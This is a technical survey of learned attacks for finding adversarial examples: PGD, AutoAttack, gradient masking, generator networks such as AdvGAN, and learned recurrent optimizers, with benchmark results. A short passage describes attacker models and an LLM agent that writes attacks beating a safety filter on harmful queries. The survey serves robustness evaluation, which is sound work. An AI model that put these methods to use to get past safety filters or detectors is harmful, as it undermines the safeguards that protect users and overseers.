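# Learned and meta-learned optimizers for generating adversarial examples

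## Fixed attacks, learned attacks and what is being learned

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually within a stated limit, so that a machine learning model gives a wrong or unwanted output. In the standard case, an attacker changes every pixel of a correctly classified photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and the classifier then labels it as a different object. Other examples include a malicious file edited to pass a malware detector and a prompt that leads a language model to answer a request it should refuse. Such inputs matter for security, and they also expose rare failures that random testing misses. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*).

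An attack is a procedure for finding adversarial examples. In most attacks, a person wrote the whole procedure, but since 2017 researchers have also trained neural networks to do some or all of the search.

### A search inside a budget

Let $f$ be a classifier, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label, and $L$ a loss, meaning a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The attack looks for a change $\delta$ to the image that solves

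$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f(x+\delta),\, y).$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. The norm in the formula measures the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual budget for CIFAR-10, a data set of small color pictures in ten classes, is 8/255, so no color value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Other norms limit the overall size of the change or the number of pixels changed. The attacker wants a wrong label, but a label is either wrong or not, so the attack uses the loss instead. The loss has a gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the loss would rise or fall as each pixel changes.

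The standard fixed attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update as

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, the sign function reduces each entry of the gradient to +1 or −1, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel that has exceeded the budget back to the budget's limit.

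In a two-pixel example, the pixel values are 0.50 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, the budget is 0.03 and the step size is 0.02. If the gradient at the start is (4.0, −0.1), its signs are +1 and −1, so PGD moves to (0.52, 0.18), which is within budget. If the gradient there is (3.0, 0.5), the next step leads to (0.54, 0.20). The first pixel is now 0.04 from its original value, so the projection reduces it to 0.53, while the second stays at 0.20. The attack then continues from (0.53, 0.20). It often runs for 20 to 100 steps and is often repeated from several random starting points.

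In the first step, both pixels moved by the same distance, although one gradient entry was forty times as large as the other. PGD's hand-designed update rule discards this difference, whereas a trained rule could keep it.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 model, whose measured accuracy fell from 47.0% to 44.0% under a stronger set of attacks. A better update rule can therefore gain only a few points over PGD on a model trained to resist it, though PGD has overestimated the accuracy of other defenses by far more.

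### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack, so a stronger attack gives a lower value. A successful attack proves that the model can be fooled on that image, since anyone can run the model on the altered image and check, but after a failed attack an adversarial example may still exist within the budget. Any one attack therefore gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, as Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. Computing the true value would require solving the maximization exactly, which is usually intractable for a neural network.

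*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of robust classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, under two attacks on the same 1,000 images. One network, a ResNet-101, keeps 46.5% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack, the standard set of four fixed attacks, so at least 43 of the images had adversarial examples that PGD missed. For another network, Swin-L, the two scores differ by only 1.6 points. Because the error in a PGD score varies from model to model, subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it.

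Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack so that researchers could test a defense without tuning anything. Its parts are:

- APGD-CE, a version of PGD that maximizes cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and that halves its step size and returns to the best point so far when progress stalls.
- Targeted APGD-DLR, which runs the same search toward each of nine wrong classes, with a loss that stays the same if all the classifier's raw scores grow by a constant factor.
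- Targeted FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong class, where the APGD attacks accept any change within the budget.
- Square Attack, a random search that recolors square patches of the image, keeps the changes that raise the loss, and needs no gradients.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks breaks it. Croce and Hein ran all four on 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all cases but one. In 13 cases the drop exceeded 10 percentage points. Results can differ greatly between the individual attacks. One CIFAR-10 model had 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.00% under targeted APGD-DLR.

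AutoAttack remains the common standard for testing robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, uses it, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 models there at the 8/255 budget alone. But AutoAttack consists of only four attacks, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* that it offers no way to tell how close it has come to the worst case, so a high score may mean a strong defense or a weak attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) offers a partial check, which is to rerun the attack on a version of the defense modified to be vulnerable by construction. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the original is poor evidence of robustness.

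### Access, adversarial training and gradient masking

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, which may be scores for every class or just the predicted class, and can often make only a limited number of queries. PGD is a white-box attack, and Square Attack is a black-box attack.

Adversarial training has been the most durable defense. The developer runs an attack such as PGD during training and trains the model to classify the resulting images correctly. Mądry and colleagues describe this as two nested optimization problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbations that maximize the loss, and the outer problem is to find the model weights that minimize that worst-case loss.

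Many other defenses only appeared to work, usually because of gradient masking, in which the defense makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. This can happen by accident. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 model that kept 79.67% accuracy under APGD-CE but only 41.16% under targeted APGD-DLR. Its raw scores were so large that the probability of the correct class rounded to one. The cross-entropy gradient then rounded to zero for almost every pixel, which left PGD without a useful gradient to follow. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the model's decisions.

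*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from one conference, all claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masking gradients. Some contained steps that have no derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. New attacks designed for these cases broke six of the seven completely and one in part. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) used attacks that don't need gradients, which reduced the accuracy of several defenses to near zero.

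A black-box attack that beats the white-box ones is a warning sign, since the white-box attacker has strictly more information. In AutoAttack's results, one model had 32.34% accuracy under the best gradient attack but only 20.44% under Square Attack, which is black-box. Researchers now routinely check for this. For example, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) proposed a defense with random internal states in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. They tested it with the version of AutoAttack for randomized models and added Square Attack, attacks transferred from another network, and runs of increasing strength.

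Gradient masking also limits learned attacks that use gradients. The trained optimizer receives the same zero gradients as PGD, and training cannot recover the missing information. A learned attack that uses the model's output scores instead avoids this particular problem.

### What makes an attack learned

Every strong evaluation so far has relied on a person to adjust the attack. Gowal and colleagues report that a common default configuration of PGD was suboptimal on every data set and model they had tested over a year, and that even their own preferred settings needed tuning case by case. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses, found that no single strategy would have worked against all of them, and concluded that attacks adapted to a defense cannot be automated. Learned attacks try to automate at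 least part of this work.

An attack is learned if some part of it, either a function inside the procedure or the perturbation from which the search starts, comes from training on attacks against other inputs or models and is kept for use on new ones. A fixed attack follows a procedure that a person wrote and that stays the same regardless of what happened on other inputs or models.

Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, give the idea a formula. Let $\omega$ be the attack's adjustable parameters and $\delta_\omega$ the perturbation it returns for model $f$ and input $x$. Training looks for

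$$\omega^* = \arg\max_\omega\ \mathbb{E}_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ L(f(x+\delta_\omega),\, y),$$

the parameters that give the highest loss on average across many models and many inputs. This is a form of meta-learning, which means training across many tasks so that what is learned helps on a new one. A task here is an attack on one input and one model.

The kinds of learned attack differ in what the trained part does.

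| Trained part | Takes in | Puts out | Still hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | The input | A whole perturbation in one pass | Budget and training loss |
| Learned optimizer | Gradients or scores at each step | The next update | Budget, projection and loss |
| Learned starting point | Nothing | The first perturbation | The search that follows |
| Learned search distribution | The record of the search so far | The odds of each possible next change | The rule for keeping a change |
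| Attacker model | An instruction, often with the target's earlier replies | A prompt | The goal and the scoring of replies |

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) replaces PGD's sign function with a small recurrent network that carries memory from step to step. Yatsura and colleagues keep Square Attack's random search but train networks to choose the size and color of the squares. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) learns a starting point by training an initial perturbation across many target images, then refines it with ordinary projected sign steps. Attacker models are language models trained to write prompts that make another model fail. They have no pixel budget, and a reward for success replaces the loss.

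Training runs as two nested loops, an arrangement that *L-SR1* (2025) describes for learned optimizers in general. A toy version for attacks replaces PGD's $\mathrm{sign}(g)$ with $\tanh(\omega g)$, where $g$ is a gradient entry and tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. A very large $\omega$ gives PGD again. With $\omega = 1$, the gradient (4.0, −0.1) from the two-pixel example produces moves of about 0.020 and −0.002, so the pixel that matters more moves further.

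The inner loop is the attack. It runs perhaps 20 steps on one image and one model with $\omega$ fixed, and records the loss after each step. The outer loop adds up those losses, differentiates back through all 20 steps to find how the total would change with $\omega$, adjusts $\omega$ a little, then repeats with another image or model. After training, $\omega$ is frozen and only the inner loop runs. The outer loop takes a lot of computation, but this training is done only once, and every later attack uses the result.

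The other kinds of learned attack fit the same scheme with small changes. A generator's inner loop is a single forward pass. An attacker model outputs discrete words, which can't be differentiated through, so its outer loop usually uses reinforcement learning to make successful prompts more likely.

### Cases near the border

PGD with a tuned step size does not count as a learned attack, because a person chose the sign function that turns gradients into directions, and tuning only scales the result. APGD changes its step size during the attack, but it does so by a hand-written rule, so it is also a fixed attack. The networks of Yatsura and colleagues do count as learned, because training produced the function that maps the recent success of the search to the next square size. This distinction is partly a convention, since the formula above also allows $\omega$ to be a step size, and the tanh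 example only barely qualifies as learned.

A network trained from scratch for each input does not count as a learned attack either, however large it is. Its weights are fitted to one image on one model and then discarded, so nothing carries over to the next image. The training is an inner loop, and the weights are a complicated parameterization of the perturbation. Reinforcement learning run separately for each image is excluded for the same reason.

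A program that searches over combinations of existing attacks is harder to classify. Scionis and colleagues start from a pool of hand-written attacks and repeatedly give more queries to whichever one improves the result most per query. They fitted the combinations on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack's approximation of the worst case on 10 of the 13 models under the largest-pixel-change norm, on 12 under a second norm, and on all 13 under a third. The combinations clearly carry over to models they were not fitted on. But each combination is a list of attacks with a query allowance for each, and the attacks themselves are unchanged, so by the definition above it is a fixed attack that a machine selected. It is also a demanding baseline for trained attacks, since comparing against it would show whether a better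 mix of existing attacks does as well.

*Claudini* (2026) takes this further with a language model agent that reads the code of more than 30 existing attacks on language models, writes a new one, runs it, studies the result and tries again. Against a safety filter from OpenAI, the agent's best algorithm succeeded on 80% of 40 held-out harmful queries, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method. Most of the progress came from recombining known methods and tuning their settings, but tuning alone was not enough. In a separate experiment, an automatic search over the settings of 25 existing attacks kept improving on its training targets while its results on new targets stalled. Although the agent is a trained network, the attack it writes is ordinary code with no trained part, so it does not count as a learned attack, whereas an attacker model does because the trained network writes the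 adversarial prompt itself.

### Two questions for the evidence

A learned attack may fail on unseen defenses, meaning defended models that played no part in its training. The difficulty depends on how the new defense differs from the models used in training. It may be the same architecture with new weights, a different architecture, a model for another data set, or a defense built on another principle. Success against new weights is weak evidence that the attack will work against a different kind of defense. Fixed attacks can also fail on new defenses, as the masked models showed, but a learned attack has the additional risk of having fitted quirks of the models it was trained on.

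A lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack's on the same images would show that a learned attack finds failures that fixed attacks miss. A similar score would not rule this out, because two attacks can break the same number of images without breaking the same ones. On the model where Square Attack left 20.44% of test images correctly classified, the four attacks together left 18.50%, so about 2% of the images were broken only by attacks that were weaker overall. The comparison therefore has to be made image by image, and with equal computation, since more steps and more random restarts also make plain PGD stronger.

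## Networks that produce a perturbation in one pass

Training adjusts a generator's weights so that the perturbations it produces in a single forward pass fool a particular classifier, whose own weights stay frozen. After training, the attacker no longer needs the classifier, because the generator relies on information about it already stored in the generator's weights. PGD, by contrast, has to compute a new gradient through the classifier at every step.

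Researchers first built generators for speed. The early results, from 2017 and 2018, predate AutoAttack and mostly concern undefended classifiers, so they are now mainly of historical interest. More recent work mostly aims to fool models the attacker cannot see.

### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a separate generator for each wrong class that the attacker might want. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's list of class probabilities, $t$ the wrong class and $g_\theta$ the generator. Training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize

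$$\sum_x \Big[\beta\, L_2\big(g_\theta(x),\, x\big) + L_2\big(f(g_\theta(x)),\, r(f(x),t)\big)\Big],$$

where $L_2$ measures the distance between two lists of numbers. The first term keeps the new image close to the original. The second pulls the classifier's output toward a goal $r$, and the constant $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. Errors flow back through the frozen classifier into the generator. The procedure needs no correct labels, only the classifier's own outputs, so it can use unlabeled images.

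Baluja and Fischer used a reranked version of the classifier's original output as the goal, instead of the simplest goal, which would put all the probability on class $t$. They set the target's entry to 1.5 times the largest probability, left the other entries alone and rescaled the list to sum to one. Suppose a classifier gives an image 0.80 for "3", 0.15 for "8" and 0.05 for "7", and the attacker wants a "7". The entry for "7" becomes 1.20, and after rescaling the goal is about 0.56 for "7", 0.37 for "3" and 0.07 for "8". The correct digit moves to second place and the rest keep their order, which should require less distortion of the image than removing all evidence of the "3".

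The generator has two variants. The perturbation variant outputs a change that the attacker adds to the image. The adversarial autoencoder generates a whole new version of the image with the adversarial change included.

The first tests used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and a classifier with 98.6% accuracy. With a strong penalty on distortion ($\beta = 0.010$), one redrawing generator made the classifier read 69.1% of the test images as the chosen wrong digit. With a tenth of that penalty, it succeeded on 95.9%, but the digits looked noticeably worse. On ImageNet, the redrawing networks made Inception ResNet v2, a strong classifier at the time, predict the chosen class on 57% to 92% of 1,000 images, depending on the architecture and the class. The perturbation networks succeeded on 43% to 86% of images for three of the classes and almost none for the fourth, volcano. The loss discourages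 large changes but sets no upper limit on them, so these rates are not comparable with results at a fixed budget such as 8/255.

The attacks transferred poorly. A generator that succeeded on 82.5% of images against its own classifier succeeded on only 15.7% against a second classifier with the same architecture but different initial weights. Against three other architectures, it succeeded on 16.1%, 7.7% and 28.9%. Targeted attacks are a demanding test, though, because any wrong digit other than the target counts as a failure.

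Baluja and Fischer then trained one generator against three classifiers at once. It succeeded on 83% to 94% of images against those three, and its success rates on the two classifiers it had not trained on rose to 34.7% and 64.1%. Training on several targets greatly improved these last two rates, but they remained far below the others even on MNIST, an easy task.

### One pattern for every image

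On ImageNet, the perturbation networks learned to add nearly the same pattern to every image. In one case, the pattern included a faint part of a soccer ball in the lower-left corner. A single pattern that fools a classifier on most images is called a universal perturbation, and other researchers trained generators to produce such patterns on purpose.

Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, fed a generator 100 random numbers instead of an image. They scaled its output to the budget and added it to every image in the data set. Different random numbers gave different patterns. At a budget equivalent to 10/255, the patterns produced a 66.6% error rate on one CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 57.2% for the leading hand-written method. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, between 0.2 and 3.3 percentage points on three networks.

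To test adversarial training, they retrained a classifier on a generator's outputs, trained a new generator against the retrained classifier, and repeated the cycle 20 times. Each retrained classifier correctly labeled almost all the images from the generator it had been trained against, but the next generator fooled it again. Attack success was only 25% lower in the last round than in the first. Testing a retrained classifier with an old generator would therefore have made it look far safer than it was.

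### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, added a second trained network to make the altered images look natural. Their system, AdvGAN, borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other. The discriminator learns to tell original images from altered ones, and the generator learns to make that difficult. The generator $G$ minimizes

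$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big).$$

The first term falls as the target classifier's output moves toward the wrong class. The second falls as the discriminator gets worse at detecting altered images. The third is zero until the overall size of the perturbation exceeds $c$, then grows with it. In the tests, the change to each pixel was also capped at 0.3 on MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

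In an MNIST test, the attack succeeded on 98.3% of images with all three terms, 91.1% without the discriminator, and 86.2% with a loss resembling that of Baluja and Fischer. The discriminator raised the success rate, although its purpose was to improve appearance. In a separate study with ImageNet-sized pictures, people asked to pick the more realistic image of a pair chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. But the perturbation budget there was only 0.01, and a change that small is hard to see whatever method produces it.

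Training the generator requires gradients from the target, which a black-box attacker does not have. Xiao and colleagues got around this with distillation, which means training a local copy to reproduce the target's outputs. The attacker then trains the generator against the copy. A copy trained only on ordinary images worked badly on CIFAR-10, with success rates of 10.3% and 13.3% on two targets, because it had never had to match the target on adversarial images. In the better version, the attacker alternates between two steps:

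1. Update the generator against the current copy.
2. Send the generator's latest images to the real target, and train the copy to match the answers.

This raised the two success rates to 78.5% and 81.8%. The attacker queries the target only during training. Some later attacks instead use queries during the attack to fine-tune a conditional generator.

Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN against three forms of adversarial training, under a weak threat model in which the attacker did not know that a defense existed. They therefore trained the generator on the undefended version of each network and tested its images on the defended version. AdvGAN had the highest success rate in 14 of 15 combinations of network and defense. The exception was an MNIST network trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, where the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single full-sized gradient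 step, succeeded on 9.0% of images and AdvGAN on 6.6%.

AdvGAN's success rates were still low. Its best result was 29.5%, on a CIFAR-10 network trained by the same method, compared with 22.8% for FGSM and 21.4% for a slower attack that optimizes each image separately. These rates measure how well the images transfer from an undefended network to a defended one, so they are little evidence of how the defense would hold up against an attacker who knew about it.

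A public challenge by Mądry and colleagues allowed a more direct comparison. It invited attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST model within a perturbation budget of 0.3. With access to the model, AdvGAN reduced its accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for PGD and 91.69% for the per-image optimization attack. This is the strongest early evidence that a generator can find failures that PGD misses, but running PGD with more random restarts might have narrowed the gap. AdvGAN's black-box entry reduced accuracy to 92.76% and ranked first among the black-box attacks submitted by then.

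### What training once saves

Researchers speak of amortization when one training run pays for many later attacks, each of them nearly free. An iterative attack costs nothing in advance and the same amount for every image. If $C$ is the cost of training, $a$ the cost of the iterative attack per image and $g$ the cost of a forward pass through the generator, the generator becomes cheaper after

$$N^* = \frac{C}{a-g}$$

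images.

Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, timed attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Ten-step PGD took 17.10 seconds (1.71 milliseconds per image), and AdvGAN took 0.12 seconds (0.012 milliseconds per image). If training the generator takes one hour, the break-even point $N^*$ is 3,600 divided by 0.001698, or about 2.1 million images. The CIFAR-10 test set has only 10,000 images, so testing a single model would be far faster with the iterative attack.

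Counting passes through the target leads to a similar conclusion and requires no assumption about hours. Xie and colleagues trained for 150 rounds on 50,000 images, which is 7.5 million forward and backward passes. A ten-step attack uses ten such passes per image, so the same number of passes would be enough to attack 750,000 images. Training also involved updating the generator, which this count leaves out.

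The result is very different for slower attacks. Xiao and colleagues reported that the per-image optimization attack needed more than three hours for 1,000 images, about 10.8 seconds each. At that rate, a generator that takes an hour to train would start saving time after roughly 330 images. The two timings come from different hardware, so only the rough size of the difference is meaningful. Generators make the most sense when the alternative is slow, when the attacker has millions of inputs, or when the attack has to run in real time. The same calculation applies to generators that produce adversarial suffixes for language model prompts.

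The formula also assumes that the target model stays the same. If the defender retrains it, the attacker may have to retrain the attack network, adding another $C$, as Hayes and Danezis had to in every round of their experiment. Adversarial training is an extreme case because the model changes at every step, so researchers who use convolutional attack networks in it have to keep training those networks too.

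### Why one pass can fall short

A break-even point means little if the cheaper attack is also weaker. For any generator $G_\omega$ that stays within the budget,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, L\big(f(x+G_\omega(x)),\,y\big)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

A generator can do worse than choosing the best perturbation for each image separately. It uses one set of weights for all images, and training improves the average result, so an unusual image can get a poor perturbation without changing that average much. A generator also has to work on images it never saw in training.

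The lack of feedback makes this worse. In the two-pixel example, the gradient for the second pixel changed sign after the first step, and PGD moved that pixel back. A generator would have to predict this reversal from the original image alone. If its prediction is wrong, the error remains because the attack never queries the target.

PGD doesn't always find the best perturbation, so a generator can beat it, but generators can also fall short of the best perturbations they could produce. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) trained some generators that saw the image and others that produced one universal pattern. Against the ImageNet classifier VGG-16, at a budget of 10/255, the universal pattern changed the prediction on 83.7% of images, while the generator that saw each image changed it on 80.8%. That generator could have ignored the image and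 output the universal pattern every time, so its lower score means that training failed to find even that solution. On the closely related VGG-19 the order was reversed, with 84.1% for the generator that saw the image and 80.1% for the universal pattern.

Direct comparisons with iterative attacks have given mixed results. Xie and colleagues compared AdvGAN with a ten-step momentum attack, in which each step also follows the direction of earlier ones. Each attack had full access to undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers and a perturbation budget of 15/255. The momentum attack succeeded on 97.5% of images against ResNet34, compared with 86.9% for AdvGAN. AdvGAN did better against VGG16, succeeding on 97.1% of images, compared with 90.3% for the momentum attack.

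The iterative results in that study look weak, however. The plain ten-step attack succeeded on only 69.1% of images against a third classifier, DenseNet121. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger ImageNet benchmark in which the same kind of attack, with access to the target, succeeded on 99.6% of images at nearly the same budget. The data sets and models differ, but beating a fixed attack that fails on almost a third of images against an undefended classifier is weak evidence for the generator.

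An attacker who has access to the target can start from the generator's output and take a few ordinary gradient steps. This restores feedback from the target but is slower than using the generator alone.

### Attacking models that the attacker cannot see

If the target is hidden and the attacker can't query it, an iterative attack gets no feedback from it either. The attacker has to craft perturbations on a surrogate, a model the attacker controls, and hope they transfer to the target. Following the surrogate's gradients very closely can even hurt transfer, because the perturbation then exploits peculiarities of that one network. Generators are therefore at much less of a disadvantage to iterative attacks here, and most generator research of recent years concerns this setting.

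Wang and colleagues compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under common settings, by default a ResNet-50 surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 1,000 test images. The strongest of the seven attacks they class as generation-based was LTP, from Nakka and Salzmann's *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*. Its generator learns to push the activations in a chosen inner layer as far as possible from their normal values, rather than targeting the classifier's final output, on the theory that different networks share such intermediate features.

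The table gives the share of images that each of four test models misclassified, and the average over all 13 test models, including the ResNet-50 itself. ViT is a vision transformer, a different kind of architecture from the surrogate's. DiffPure is a defense that tries to clean the image with a diffusion model before classifying it.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ViT | Adversarially trained model | DiffPure | Average |
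|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ten-step attack | 17.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 8.7% | 27.7% |
| LTP, the best generator | 98.8% | 53.5% | 41.1% | 26.0% | 75.1% |
| OPS, the best per-image attack | 98.7% | 90.6% | 60.9% | 88.9% | 91.2% |

LTP transfers to ordinary networks far better than the plain attack does, but its advantage on the adversarially trained model is only 1.4 points. All seven generation-based attacks scored between 38.4% and 45.7% on that model. The measure counts every wrong label, so some of those errors may be mistakes the model would have made on the unaltered images.

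OPS, which optimizes each image separately and combines gradients from many randomly altered versions of the problem, did much better than LTP on three of the four models shown. LTP's generator still takes much less computation to run, but the best hand-written transfer attacks are now stronger. Wang and colleagues also found that many newer attacks do not beat older baselines under equal settings, which is a reason to be careful with results from comparisons that researchers chose for their own papers.

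The NODE-AdvGAN study, revised in 2025, shows how such a generator works and where its gains come from. Xie and colleagues kept AdvGAN's discriminator and three-part loss but replaced the generator with a small simulated motion. The image starts at $v_0 = x$ and moves in five steps,

$$v_{k+1} = v_k + 0.01\,F(v_k, t_k),$$

where $F$ is a trained network with six convolutional layers and $t_k$ is the time at step $k$. This resembles the loop in PGD, but $F$ never receives a gradient from the target, so the whole calculation is still a single pass through a generator.

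Their second change was to clip the generator's output at 10/255 during training, although the attack may change each pixel by up to 15/255 in the test. They suggest that a tighter limit makes the generator learn features that matter to many models.

With VGG16 as the surrogate on CIFAR-10, the original AdvGAN fooled ResNet34 on 45.6% of images and DenseNet121 on 34.7%. The new generator alone reached 45.6% and 40.6%, and adding the tighter training limit raised these rates to 71.2% and 65.9%. Most of the improvement came from the limit, which also helped the original AdvGAN. Without the limit, both generators transferred worse than a hand-written attack with momentum, which reached 57.7% and 52.0%. Xie and colleagues chose the limit based on transfer to three other networks, including close relatives of ResNet34 and DenseNet121, so an attacker with no such networks to tune on might do worse.

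*NAT* (2025) extends attacks on inner features by training a separate generator for each chosen neuron of the source network. The tests cover 41 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids, at a budget of 10/255. For transfer to classifiers of birds, aircraft and cars, the attack uses 40 generators per target, ranked in advance on a held-out model. This multiplies the compute needed for training, and results from 40 generators are not comparable with those from a single pass. *NAT* also points out that LTP needed held-out models to choose which layer to attack. Attacks on "unknown" models therefore often depend on some knowledge of similar models.

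*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) objects that most evaluations also assume the attacker knows the target's training data and list of labels. Someone attacking a commercial system may know neither, so success rates measured under these assumptions probably overstate the threat to such a system.

Studies also differ in what is new at test time. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) describes Tricker, a reusable attack on detectors of AI-generated images. In its main transfer test, Tricker trains on images from some generators and then disguises images from another. In most cases, this substantially reduced the number of new images the detectors caught. Because the attack was trained and tested against the same detector, the result shows that it transfers to a new source of images, but not whether it would fool a new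 detector.

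## Recurrent networks that replace the update rule

A generator gets no feedback from its target during the attack, which is its main weakness compared with PGD. A learned optimizer keeps PGD's loop, with a fresh gradient at every step, and replaces only the rule that turns each gradient into an update. The idea comes from work on training neural networks, where it ran into serious difficulties that matter much less for attacks. Most of the studies below date from 2016 to 2020 and are now of historical interest.

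### One small network for every coordinate

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights step by step to lower a loss. People wrote the usual rules for doing this, such as the popular optimizer Adam. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the hand-written rule with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next. If $w_t$ are the weights being trained, $\ell$ is their loss and $h_t$ is the memory, the rule is

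$$(u_t,\, h_{t+1}) = m_\phi\big(\nabla \ell(w_t),\, h_t\big), \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + u_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the move and $\phi$ are the parameters of the recurrent network $m$.

Even a small classifier has tens of thousands of weights, so a recurrent network that took in all their gradients at once would be enormous. Andrychowicz and colleagues instead applied one small network, with two layers of 20 hidden units, to each weight separately. The network keeps a different state for each weight but uses the same parameters $\phi$ for all of them.

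They trained the optimizer with the two nested loops described earlier, backpropagating the summed losses through its steps. Counting only the final loss would match the real goal more closely, but then the earlier steps would supply no training signal of their own. They also treated the gradients the optimizer receives as fixed inputs, although those gradients depend on its earlier updates. This approximation avoids computing second derivatives.

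On a small MNIST classifier, the trained optimizer beat four hand-written rules with tuned learning rates. It was trained on runs of 100 steps but still did better than those rules when runs continued to 200. It also worked on classifiers with twice as many hidden units or a second hidden layer. But it failed when Andrychowicz and colleagues changed the classifier's activation function from a sigmoid to a ReLU, which changed how the loss responds to each update and mattered more than a change in size. An attack optimizer could fail in the same way on a defense that works differently from those it was trained on.

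### Short horizons and exploding gradients

Training a realistic network takes many thousands of steps, and backpropagating through all of them for every update of $\phi$ requires too much computation. Researchers therefore trained optimizers on short runs and hoped they would also work on long ones. Wu, Ren and colleagues showed in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (2018) that this makes the optimizer much too cautious.

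They explain this with a loss shaped like a long, narrow valley and noisy gradients. Large steps make the weights bounce between the steep walls, which keeps the loss high. Smaller steps stop the bouncing and lower the loss at once, but they also slow progress along the valley floor, a drawback that shows only much later. An optimizer judged on a short run therefore learns to take small steps. In experiments with a horizon of 100 steps, the chosen learning rates were too small by several orders of magnitude.

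Longer training runs reduce this bias but cause a second problem. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, demonstrated it with a rule that has only one learned parameter, the learning rate $\eta$ in ordinary gradient descent. After $T$ steps, the loss changes with $\eta$ as

$$\frac{d\,\ell(w_T)}{d\eta} = -\Big\langle g_T,\ \sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\Big(\prod_{j=i+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta H_j)\Big)\, g_i \Big\rangle,$$

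where $g_i$ is the gradient at step $i$ and $H_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives at step $j$. The effect of an early move passes through one factor $(I-\eta H_j)$ for every later step. If each factor stretches some direction by 1.2, the first move of a ten-step run passes through nine factors, which multiply it by about 5. In a run of 100 steps, the 99 factors multiply it by about 69 million.

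Gradients of that size are useless for training. They arise because a tiny change in the update rule can lead a long run to a completely different minimum. Metz and colleagues found that the final loss varied smoothly with the optimizer's parameters when runs lasted only a few steps, but changed abruptly when they lasted many. Averaging the loss over random changes to those parameters let them train the optimizer on runs of 10,000 steps. The learned optimizer was then faster than tuned hand-written rules on the kind of network used to train it.

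### Why attacks are an easier case

An attack often takes only ten steps, so its optimizer can be trained on complete runs. If the attacker also runs it for ten steps, training covers the full horizon and short-horizon bias doesn't arise. Wu and colleagues make the same exception for few-shot learning, where the real task is also short. Gradients are also less likely to explode over only ten steps.

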